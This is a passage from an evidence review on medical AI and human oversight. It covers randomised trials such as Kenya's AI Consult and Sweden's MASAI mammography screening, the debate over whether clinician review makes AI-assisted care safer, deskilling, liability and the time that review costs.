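The notes may also have improved more than the care did. Clinicians could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, but that does not prove that patients received the treatment. When researchers counted specific decisions, they found no clear improvement. Clinicians used or withheld antibiotics correctly for 42% of feverish patients with AI Consult and 46% without it. They started treatment for 17% of patients with newly diagnosed high blood pressure with AI Consult and 24% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and there were too few patients to rule out a modest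 benefit.

The comparison group may also have learned from AI Consult before the trial. Enrolment began at the same network of clinics four days after the 2025 study ended, so some of the clinical officers working without AI Consult had probably just spent weeks using it. If they had learned to avoid common mistakes, the difference between the groups would have shrunk.

Six patients died and 27 went to hospital during the trial. Independent reviewers attributed none of these events to AI Consult. Agweyu and colleagues caution that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

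#### How clinicians responded to red alerts

The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial, judging both the advice and the clinical officer's response to it.

| Panel's view of the advice | Fully followed | Partly followed | Not followed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 180 | 532 | 206 | 918 |
| Neutral | 6 | 25 | 9 | 40 |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 9 | 16 | 17 | 42 |
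| All alerts | 195 | 573 | 232 | 1,000 |

The panel considered 716 of the 1,000 responses unjustified. In these, the clinical officer followed only part of the advice in 487 cases, ignored it in 214 and followed it fully in just 15. The main problem was therefore under-reliance, even though clinical officers had to view red alerts.

The figure of 716 may overstate the problem. Following only part of an alert can be sensible, for example when the clinic does not stock the recommended drug. The panel also judged each decision from the record, without seeing the patient. But the ignored alerts are harder to excuse, since the panel thought ignoring the advice was justified in only 18 of 232 cases.

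Clinical officers also sometimes over-relied on the alerts. They at least partly followed 25 of the 42 unsafe or inappropriate alerts (60%), compared with 712 of the 918 safe ones (78%), and fully followed about a fifth of each. The quality of the advice therefore only modestly affected whether they followed it, much as in the experiments with written cases. Coaching clinicians to act on more red alerts would mostly help, because only about 4% contained bad advice, but it could also lead them to follow more of the bad advice.

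The review did not include yellow alerts, so it cannot show whether making an alert red led clinicians to take the same advice more seriously.

#### The version without colours

An earlier version of AI Consult had no tiers and gave text feedback only when clinicians clicked a button to request it. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,469 visits from 2024 in which clinicians had used this version. Physicians found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 of the visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted the advice at least partly in 67 of those cases (58%). Clinicians acted on only 22% of the advice that could have reduced a risk in their original notes.

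The later trial does not show that the colours reversed this pattern, even though clinicians followed safe alerts more often than unsafe ones, because the studies counted different things. An audit of the most serious cases in the earlier study found that many were judgement calls, and that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. The clinician could "adopt" that advice by keeping her plan, but had to change it to adopt helpful advice.

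The colours were one of several changes in the later version, which also ran automatically and had Kenyan guidelines in its instructions. Penda had also coached clinicians to use it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

Sweden's MASAI trial used tiers to decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. An AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Radiologists could see the scores, and the system marked suspicious areas on mammograms scored 8 or higher. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

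*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, reports that about 90% of scans in the AI group went to only one radiologist each. That averages about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, or 45% fewer, close to the 44% reduction recorded in the trial. The saving in radiologists' time therefore came almost entirely from the tiers.

The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. This is a reasonable measure of harm from missed cancers, because each woman with an interval cancer had gone home from screening without a diagnosis. Among 105,915 women, Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group (about 82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the comparison group (about 93).

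The ratio between these rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided to count AI-supported screening as no worse if the confidence interval ruled out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and its upper limit, an 18% increase, just met this standard. The result does not show that AI-supported screening prevents interval cancers. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports an absolute difference of between 0.70 fewer and 0.28 more interval cancers per 1,000 women.

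Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group and 73.8% in the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The gain in sensitivity, which is calculated by counting interval cancers as missed, can overstate the benefit. The published figures imply that radiologists detected nearly 80 more cancers in the AI group than in the comparison group (about 340 versus 260), but the AI group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save some women's lives, but it may also lead to treatment for cancers that would never have harmed them.

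### Why neither trial isolates tiering

Both trials compared a tiered AI system with no AI. Neither included a group that used the same AI without tiers, so the trials cannot show how much the tiers contributed.

In the Kenyan trial, clinicians with AI Consult received both advice and colours. No group saw the same advice without tiers, for example with the same bell icon for every concern, so it is unclear whether the colours contributed to the reduction in errors or the advice alone was responsible. The lack of a clear effect on patients does not count against tiers, because the colours may have made good advice more effective in a trial too small to detect the benefit. They may also have made no difference.

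MASAI has a similar problem because its AI both sorted scans and added marks that radiologists saw while reading them. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, distinguishes these as two separate ways to add AI to screening, along with a third, using AI as an independent second reader.

Extra readings cannot explain the extra cancers detected, because two radiologists read every scan in the comparison group, while the tiered system gave 90% of scans only one reading and none more than two. The AI's marks may have drawn radiologists' attention to cancers they would have missed, or a high score may have made them look more carefully. Removing the second radiologist from most scans may even have reduced detection, but if so, the AI's other effects outweighed the loss.

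To measure that downside, a trial would need a group in which two radiologists read every scan with the same scores and marks. A group with second readings assigned at random, like the shuffled tiers proposed above, would show whether the AI chose the right scans. MASAI had neither group, so its results support adopting the whole package but don't show whether a different set of tiers would work better.

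The results may not apply to language models either. In screening, the question is the same for every woman, and researchers can follow her to check the answer. A single score can therefore sort all the scans. A language model's advice may concern a drug dose, a missed diagnosis or an urgent referral, and researchers have not shown that a single score can rank the risks of all three.

### Other trials that direct attention by AI score

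Another breast screening trial, AITIC, went further than MASAI by removing human readers from the lowest tier. According to AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, AI alone classed low-risk scans as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%, and cancer detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women.

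However, the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, which meant about seven more women called back for each extra cancer detected. AuntMinnie reports that this met the trial's standard for being no worse, but the abstract reproduced by France's Institut national du cancer states that it did not. Like MASAI, the trial tested sorting and AI support together.

A German study of 463,094 women found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without it, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. But *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists chose whether to use the AI. The two groups of scans may therefore have differed in other ways.

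#### Warnings about hospital patients

Some hospital AI systems use tiers to show staff which patients need attention. The CONCERN system uses patterns in nurses' records, such as how often they check on a patient, to estimate each patient's risk of getting worse, and updates a green, yellow or red score every hour. In a randomised study of nearly 60,000 patients, the risk of death was 35.6% lower with the system and hospital stays were 11.2% shorter, according to CU Anschutz's *Nurses Power AI Model to Improve Care of Hospitalized Patients*.

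This benefit is much larger than either main trial found, but the comparison group received usual care without the system. The prediction itself may have helped, and showing it as a plain number might have worked as well as showing it in three colours.

A randomised trial of AI readings of heart tracings offers a better hint that directing physicians' attention matters. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, reports that the system warned physicians about patients it classified as at high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days in the group whose physicians received warnings, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The reduction occurred mainly among high-risk patients, whose rate of death was 31% lower with warnings (95% confidence interval 10% to 47%).

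One would expect that pattern if the warnings led physicians to give high-risk patients more care. But it does not show that selective warnings work better than giving physicians every patient's score, because no group received the scores without the warnings.

Studies without random assignment are harder to interpret. NJBIZ's *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* reports on 11 New Jersey hospitals where an AI score alerts emergency response teams. Deaths among high-risk patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the system, but other changes in care could have contributed.

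In a Korean study, *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, 1.06% of patients had a cardiac arrest when staff reassessed or treated them within 24 hours of an AI alert, compared with 2.07% when staff did not. The researchers grouped patients by how staff responded, so the difference may have other causes. Staff who respond quickly to alerts may also provide better care in other ways, and some patients may have had a cardiac arrest before staff had time to reassess them.

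A randomised trial planned in Korea should avoid this problem. *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which groups of patients switch from usual care to AI-supported care at randomly assigned times. The trial will test the alert system as a whole, so it also will not show whether the same predictions would work as well without an alert threshold.

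## Does more human review make AI-assisted care safer?

More human review makes care safer only if reviewers recognise the AI's mistakes and leave most of its correct answers alone. Most tiered schemes are built on the assumption that reviewers will do both. For example, *Balancing Innovation and Control*, an article on the EU's AI Act, recommends human oversight in proportion to the harm a patient could suffer. Some critics reply that clinicians are too busy to catch the errors. Others argue that a clinician who overrules a more accurate system will usually make its answers worse. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from written or simulated cases.

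### Can a busy clinician be the last safeguard?

Suppose an endocrinologist sees what looks like a harmless cyst on a patient's thyroid ultrasound, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may get unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify her decision not to take a biopsy, and she may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the AI was right.

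Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician in the loop*, use this example to argue that clinicians cannot be the final guarantors of an AI system's safety. The FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that, in practice, this requires people with little time or attention to spare to find errors in systems they cannot inspect, and moves responsibility for safety from developers to doctors.

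In the thyroid example, disagreeing with the AI takes more work than agreeing with it. A rule that requires a written reason only when a clinician overrides the AI would therefore push her towards accepting its advice. Akgün and Akgün's third tier avoids this by requiring a reason whether she accepts the advice or overrides it.

Some errors may also be invisible to any single reviewer. Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, argue that human review misses harms that fall on particular groups of patients. If a tool overlooked a disease more often in one group, a physician who saw a few of those patients a month would have little chance of noticing. Finding the pattern would require comparing results across thousands of patients. Abulibdeh and colleagues add that constant human review is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large caseloads.

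Both articles make arguments without testing them experimentally, but Biro and colleagues' results with AI-drafted messages support those arguments. Qazi and colleagues' trial suggests that giving physicians more time may not be enough.

### Review that exists only on paper

Akgün and Akgün count oversight as an "epistemic placebo" if it produces a record of compliance but lacks at least one of four things:

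- a reviewer who is competent in the relevant field
- a set process that specifies when the reviewer makes which decisions
- enforceable consequences for skipping the process
- a record of what reviewers did and what happened as a result

A hospital with gaps is exempt if it has documented them and set a date to fix them. Akgün and Akgün suggest three warning signs for auditors: no named and qualified reviewer, no record of whether reviewers accepted, rejected or changed each output, and no enforceable authority to override the AI.

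A hospital could pass all three checks while its reviewers approved dangerous drafts. A named, qualified physician with full authority can still click "accept" on a message that fails to mention a blood clot. Auditors could detect this only by re-examining a sample of accepted outputs and counting the errors the reviewers missed.

The signs also leave out time. A commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, as summarised in Duke Health's *Comment*, lists four conditions for effective oversight: time, knowledge of the system, authority to challenge it and a practical ability to intervene. Time is easy to audit. For example, a physician who has to approve 120 drafts in two hours has an average of one minute for each, regardless of her authority.

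### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Even a careful reviewer can lower accuracy if the AI is right more often than she is. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported the first well-known sign of this, from a trial in late 2023. Access to GPT-4 made little difference to physicians' diagnostic scores, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than physicians working without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

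Two later trials found a smaller gap between the AI alone and physicians using it. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* tested 92 physicians on decisions about treatment and further tests, and Everett and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4 customised for collaboration.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
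| Diagnosis, Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment and testing decisions, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Diagnosis, customised GPT-4, Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% to 85% | 87% |

(The 92% comes from *Augmentation or erosion?*. The scores are not comparable between trials, because the cases and marking schemes differed.)

In the trial of treatment decisions, the scores of the AI alone and of physicians using it differed by 0.9 points, with a confidence interval from −7.2 to 9.0, so the physicians may have improved the model's answers, worsened them or made no difference.

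The marking scheme also put reviewers at a disadvantage because it gave points for good recommendations but took none away for bad ones, so a physician gained nothing by deleting a dangerous suggestion. The researchers rated potential harm separately and judged it severe in 7.7% of responses from physicians with GPT-4 and 7.5% from those without. This comparison does not show how many harmful suggestions the physicians removed.

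Inexperience may explain part of the gap. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) points out that many participants in such studies had never used an advanced language model. In the treatment trial, 19 of the 92 physicians had used one at most once. But the gap persists with newer models. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 study, physicians using GPT-5.4 still scored below the best models working alone.

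#### The argument for removing the reviewer

Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues conclude in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, a 2026 essay in JAMA, that human review is likely to worsen care once AI is consistently better than physicians. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes their main evidence, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people with AI improved results where the people were better than the AI, but produced worse results than the AI alone where the AI was better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that physicians working with AI did no better than AI alone.

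Emanuel argues in an interview (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*) that if an AI system is right 99.9% of the time, a doctor who corrects it has few errors to find and many chances to introduce new ones.

The arithmetic supports him if all mistakes are equally serious. If the AI is right in 9,990 of 10,000 cases and a reviewer corrects half of its ten errors, she lowers overall accuracy by overturning more than five right answers, or about one in 2,000. If the AI is right in only 8,000 cases and she corrects half of its 2,000 errors, she can overturn up to one right answer in eight without lowering accuracy. Choudhury and colleagues' participants rejected about one right recommendation in six, which would be too many in either case.

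However, some mistakes are more serious than others. If each of the AI's ten errors would kill a patient, and overturning a right answer usually leads to one more blood test, a reviewer who corrects five of the errors is well worth having, even if she also overturns 100 right answers. The meta-analysis results are also averages, so a reviewer who lowers overall accuracy could still raise it in the few cases where she knows something the AI does not.

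Two of the essay's four authors have a financial interest in the answer. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

### Why simulated cases don't settle who should review whom

Some of the largest gaps between AI and physicians come from MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that Microsoft AI presented in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) explains that MAI-DxO uses a simulated panel of experts to decide what to ask, which tests to order and when to change its working diagnosis. Most medical AI systems instead receive all the facts of a case at once.

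EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians scored 47%.

These scores are strong evidence that the AI could help physicians, but they show much less about whether physicians could catch the AI's errors. In 100 emergency cases, physicians get 53 wrong and the AI gets 20 wrong, so the AI must be right in at least 33 of the cases that physicians get wrong. But the scores do not show how far their errors overlap, so physicians could be right in all 20 of the cases the AI gets wrong, or in none of them. The comparison also did not test review, since nobody in it checked anyone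 else's answers.

The simulation also left out some of the work where a clinician might add the most. The AI received written answers to its questions about symptoms and written results for the examinations it ordered. In a clinic, a patient may forget a symptom, or a clinician examining his abdomen may misjudge what she feels. The physicians worked alone, without the specialists they might normally consult. The cases ended with a diagnosis, so the simulation did not test whether treatment would have gone well.

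Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO. Researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. This should show how well the system performs with real patients, but it will not show whether review helps unless some physicians also review the system's assessments.

Another study in *Science* did include real emergency cases, according to epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026). Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The model worked from patients' histories and medical profiles, so it too depended on information somebody had already collected.

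Better diagnoses also may not lead to better health. In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji replies to the JAMA essay that, in decades of hospital quality improvement, doing better on a measurable step of care has often failed to improve outcomes. He cites the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, where clinicians' notes improved but treatment failures did not clearly fall.

#### AI without a reviewer in real patients

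A few studies have tested AI on real patients with little or no human review. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in 900 people with diabetes that tested a system for detecting diabetic eye disease without a specialist checking its reading. The system detected 87.2% of cases and correctly cleared 90.7% of people without the disease, which met the targets agreed with the FDA. It missed about one in eight cases, and the trial did not show whether a specialist would have found those cases.

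Medical Economics reports that in a 2023 randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. In Sweden's MASAI trial, AI cut radiologists' reading by 44% without an unacceptable rise in interval cancers.

All three systems did one narrow job with a clear measure of success. Their results count against the view that every medical AI output needs human review, but they are weak evidence about a language model that might be asked anything. The insulin trial also compared the AI only with ordinary care, not with AI whose doses were checked by a clinician.

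### Do clinicians lose the skills that review requires?

A reviewer has to be able to spot what the AI missed, and regular use of AI might weaken that ability. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied endoscopists who use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancer. Before AI became routine, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. After it became routine, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without it.

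Researchers disagree about how strong this evidence is. Emanuel and colleagues cite it as a documented loss of skill and a reason to expect AI's lead over physicians to grow. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes it as a "signal", because it comes from one study that compared two periods. Other things may have changed between them, for instance if the later patients had fewer adenomas or the endoscopists were busier. The review concludes that the evidence does not establish how large such losses are or how long they last.

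If the loss is real, its effect depends on how often clinicians have to work without AI. In two randomised trials that the review describes, AI raised the share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. A loss of 6 points without AI would outweigh a gain of 9 to 14 points with it only if endoscopists used AI for fewer than about 30% to 40% of patients. This assumes that the gain would not shrink as endoscopists lost skill, which neither trial could show.

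This loss of skill would matter more for tiered oversight, which relies on clinicians to notice the AI's mistakes. A schedule of checks that worked in its first year could become less effective even if no one changed it. Hospitals could watch for this by having clinicians handle some cases without AI and tracking their results. Emanuel acknowledges that clinicians would also need those skills during a power cut or cyberattack.

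### What can a clinician see that the AI cannot?

The best argument for review is that a clinician may have information the AI never received. She may have examined the patient, watched him walk into the room or heard him say he won't take another tablet. This kind of knowledge let physicians correct the AI-drafted emergency discharge document by deleting procedures that nobody had performed.

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* gives another example. A 32-year-old woman who took a drug for acid reflux wrote in a message that she was constantly nauseous. The AI's draft reply suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Her physician deleted that suggestion and asked whether she could be pregnant.

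This second kind of advantage may not last. The physician had no information that the AI lacked but asked a better question, and language models are improving at that. According to Medical Economics, Google's AMIE system and physicians each interviewed simulated patients in 159 cases, and physician judges approved of AMIE's history-taking in 85% of cases and the physicians' in 50%. Knowledge that physicians gain by touching or treating the patient is harder for AI to replace.

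In the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, clinicians ignored about two in five of the unsafe red alerts, but they also ignored about 12 safe alerts for every unsafe one they ignored. Letting them overrule the AI therefore protected patients overall only if following an unsafe alert would have done at least 12 times as much harm as ignoring a safe one. That is plausible if the unsafe alerts recommended dangerous drugs and the safe ones mostly suggested minor improvements, but the trial did not report harms in a way that shows whether it was true.

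Some parts of care also have no correct answer for an AI to find. In *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, Rattan (2025), who advises an organisation that defends doctors in legal cases, accepts that clinicians may come to introduce more errors than they correct. But he argues that they are still essential for discussing uncertain outcomes with patients and obtaining consent. This is a reason to keep clinicians in charge of decisions, but it does not require them to recheck every dose.

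### Who is responsible when the reviewer misses an error?

Patients and doctors want a person to be responsible for care. In a survey cited by *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3% of patients thought it necessary for an endoscopist to oversee AI. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports a survey in which 99% of physicians wanted to keep final authority over AI-assisted recommendations.

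That authority exposes physicians to liability, because the law generally assumes that a physician uses her own judgement when she consults AI. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), the physician Robert Wachter recalls Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford, asking whether it is fair that the reviewing physician is the one sued when an AI goes wrong after being right the last 20 times. A doctor interviewed for *Evaluating accountability, transparency, and bias in AI-assisted healthcare decision-making*, a British study, asked how much of the blame should fall on the developers.

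According to *Integrating trust into artificial intelligence for medicine*, hospitals may also share liability if they use an untested tool or fail to train their staff, and developers may be liable if the system is flawed. But the article adds that there is still no clear guidance on how to divide responsibility fairly.

Several proposals would divide responsibility in advance. Akgün and Akgün would make developers responsible for validating and updating the model, and leave hospitals responsible for the checking. Abulibdeh and colleagues go further and would shift liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and use the tools.

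Shifting liability from physicians to developers and hospitals could make review more effective as well as fairer. Developers and hospitals can retrain the model or reduce the number of drafts a physician has to review, which she can't do herself. If they paid for the errors she missed, they would have a stronger reason to fix the causes. If she alone pays, a hospital can add another sign-off at little cost to itself, whether or not the sign-off catches anything. However, a clinician with no liability might check less carefully.

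### What does review cost?

Every extra check takes time from other patients. The largest study of AI-drafted replies to patients suggests that correcting a draft can take longer than writing one from scratch. Dartmouth researchers analysed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians at a rural health system, and used a tool to compare AI drafts with replies that clinicians would send. The drafts were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate details and failed to ask follow-up questions.

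The study estimated how much editing the drafts needed but has not yet measured how long the editing takes. Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that the benefit would be substantial only if physicians edited less than 30% of a draft, and that editing 75% of it may take longer than starting over.

Adapting the AI to how individual physicians write reduced editing by 26%. On Burdick's figures, a draft that needed 75% editing would still need about 55% after that reduction, and only drafts that originally needed about 40% editing or less would fall below his 30% threshold.

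Extra time with AI can be worthwhile. In the trial of treatment decisions, physicians with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case and still scored 5.4 points higher after the researchers adjusted for the time. But the cases were difficult, so there was a lot to gain.

Carefully reviewing AI drafts of replies to routine messages can take as much time as the drafts save. If a reply takes four minutes to write and a draft saves 25% of that, the physician gains one minute, which she loses if she spends a minute comparing the draft with the patient's record. A hospital could require this check only for messages about urgent problems, but a person or a program would have to identify them, and a question about nausea from a woman on a reflux drug would probably look routine.
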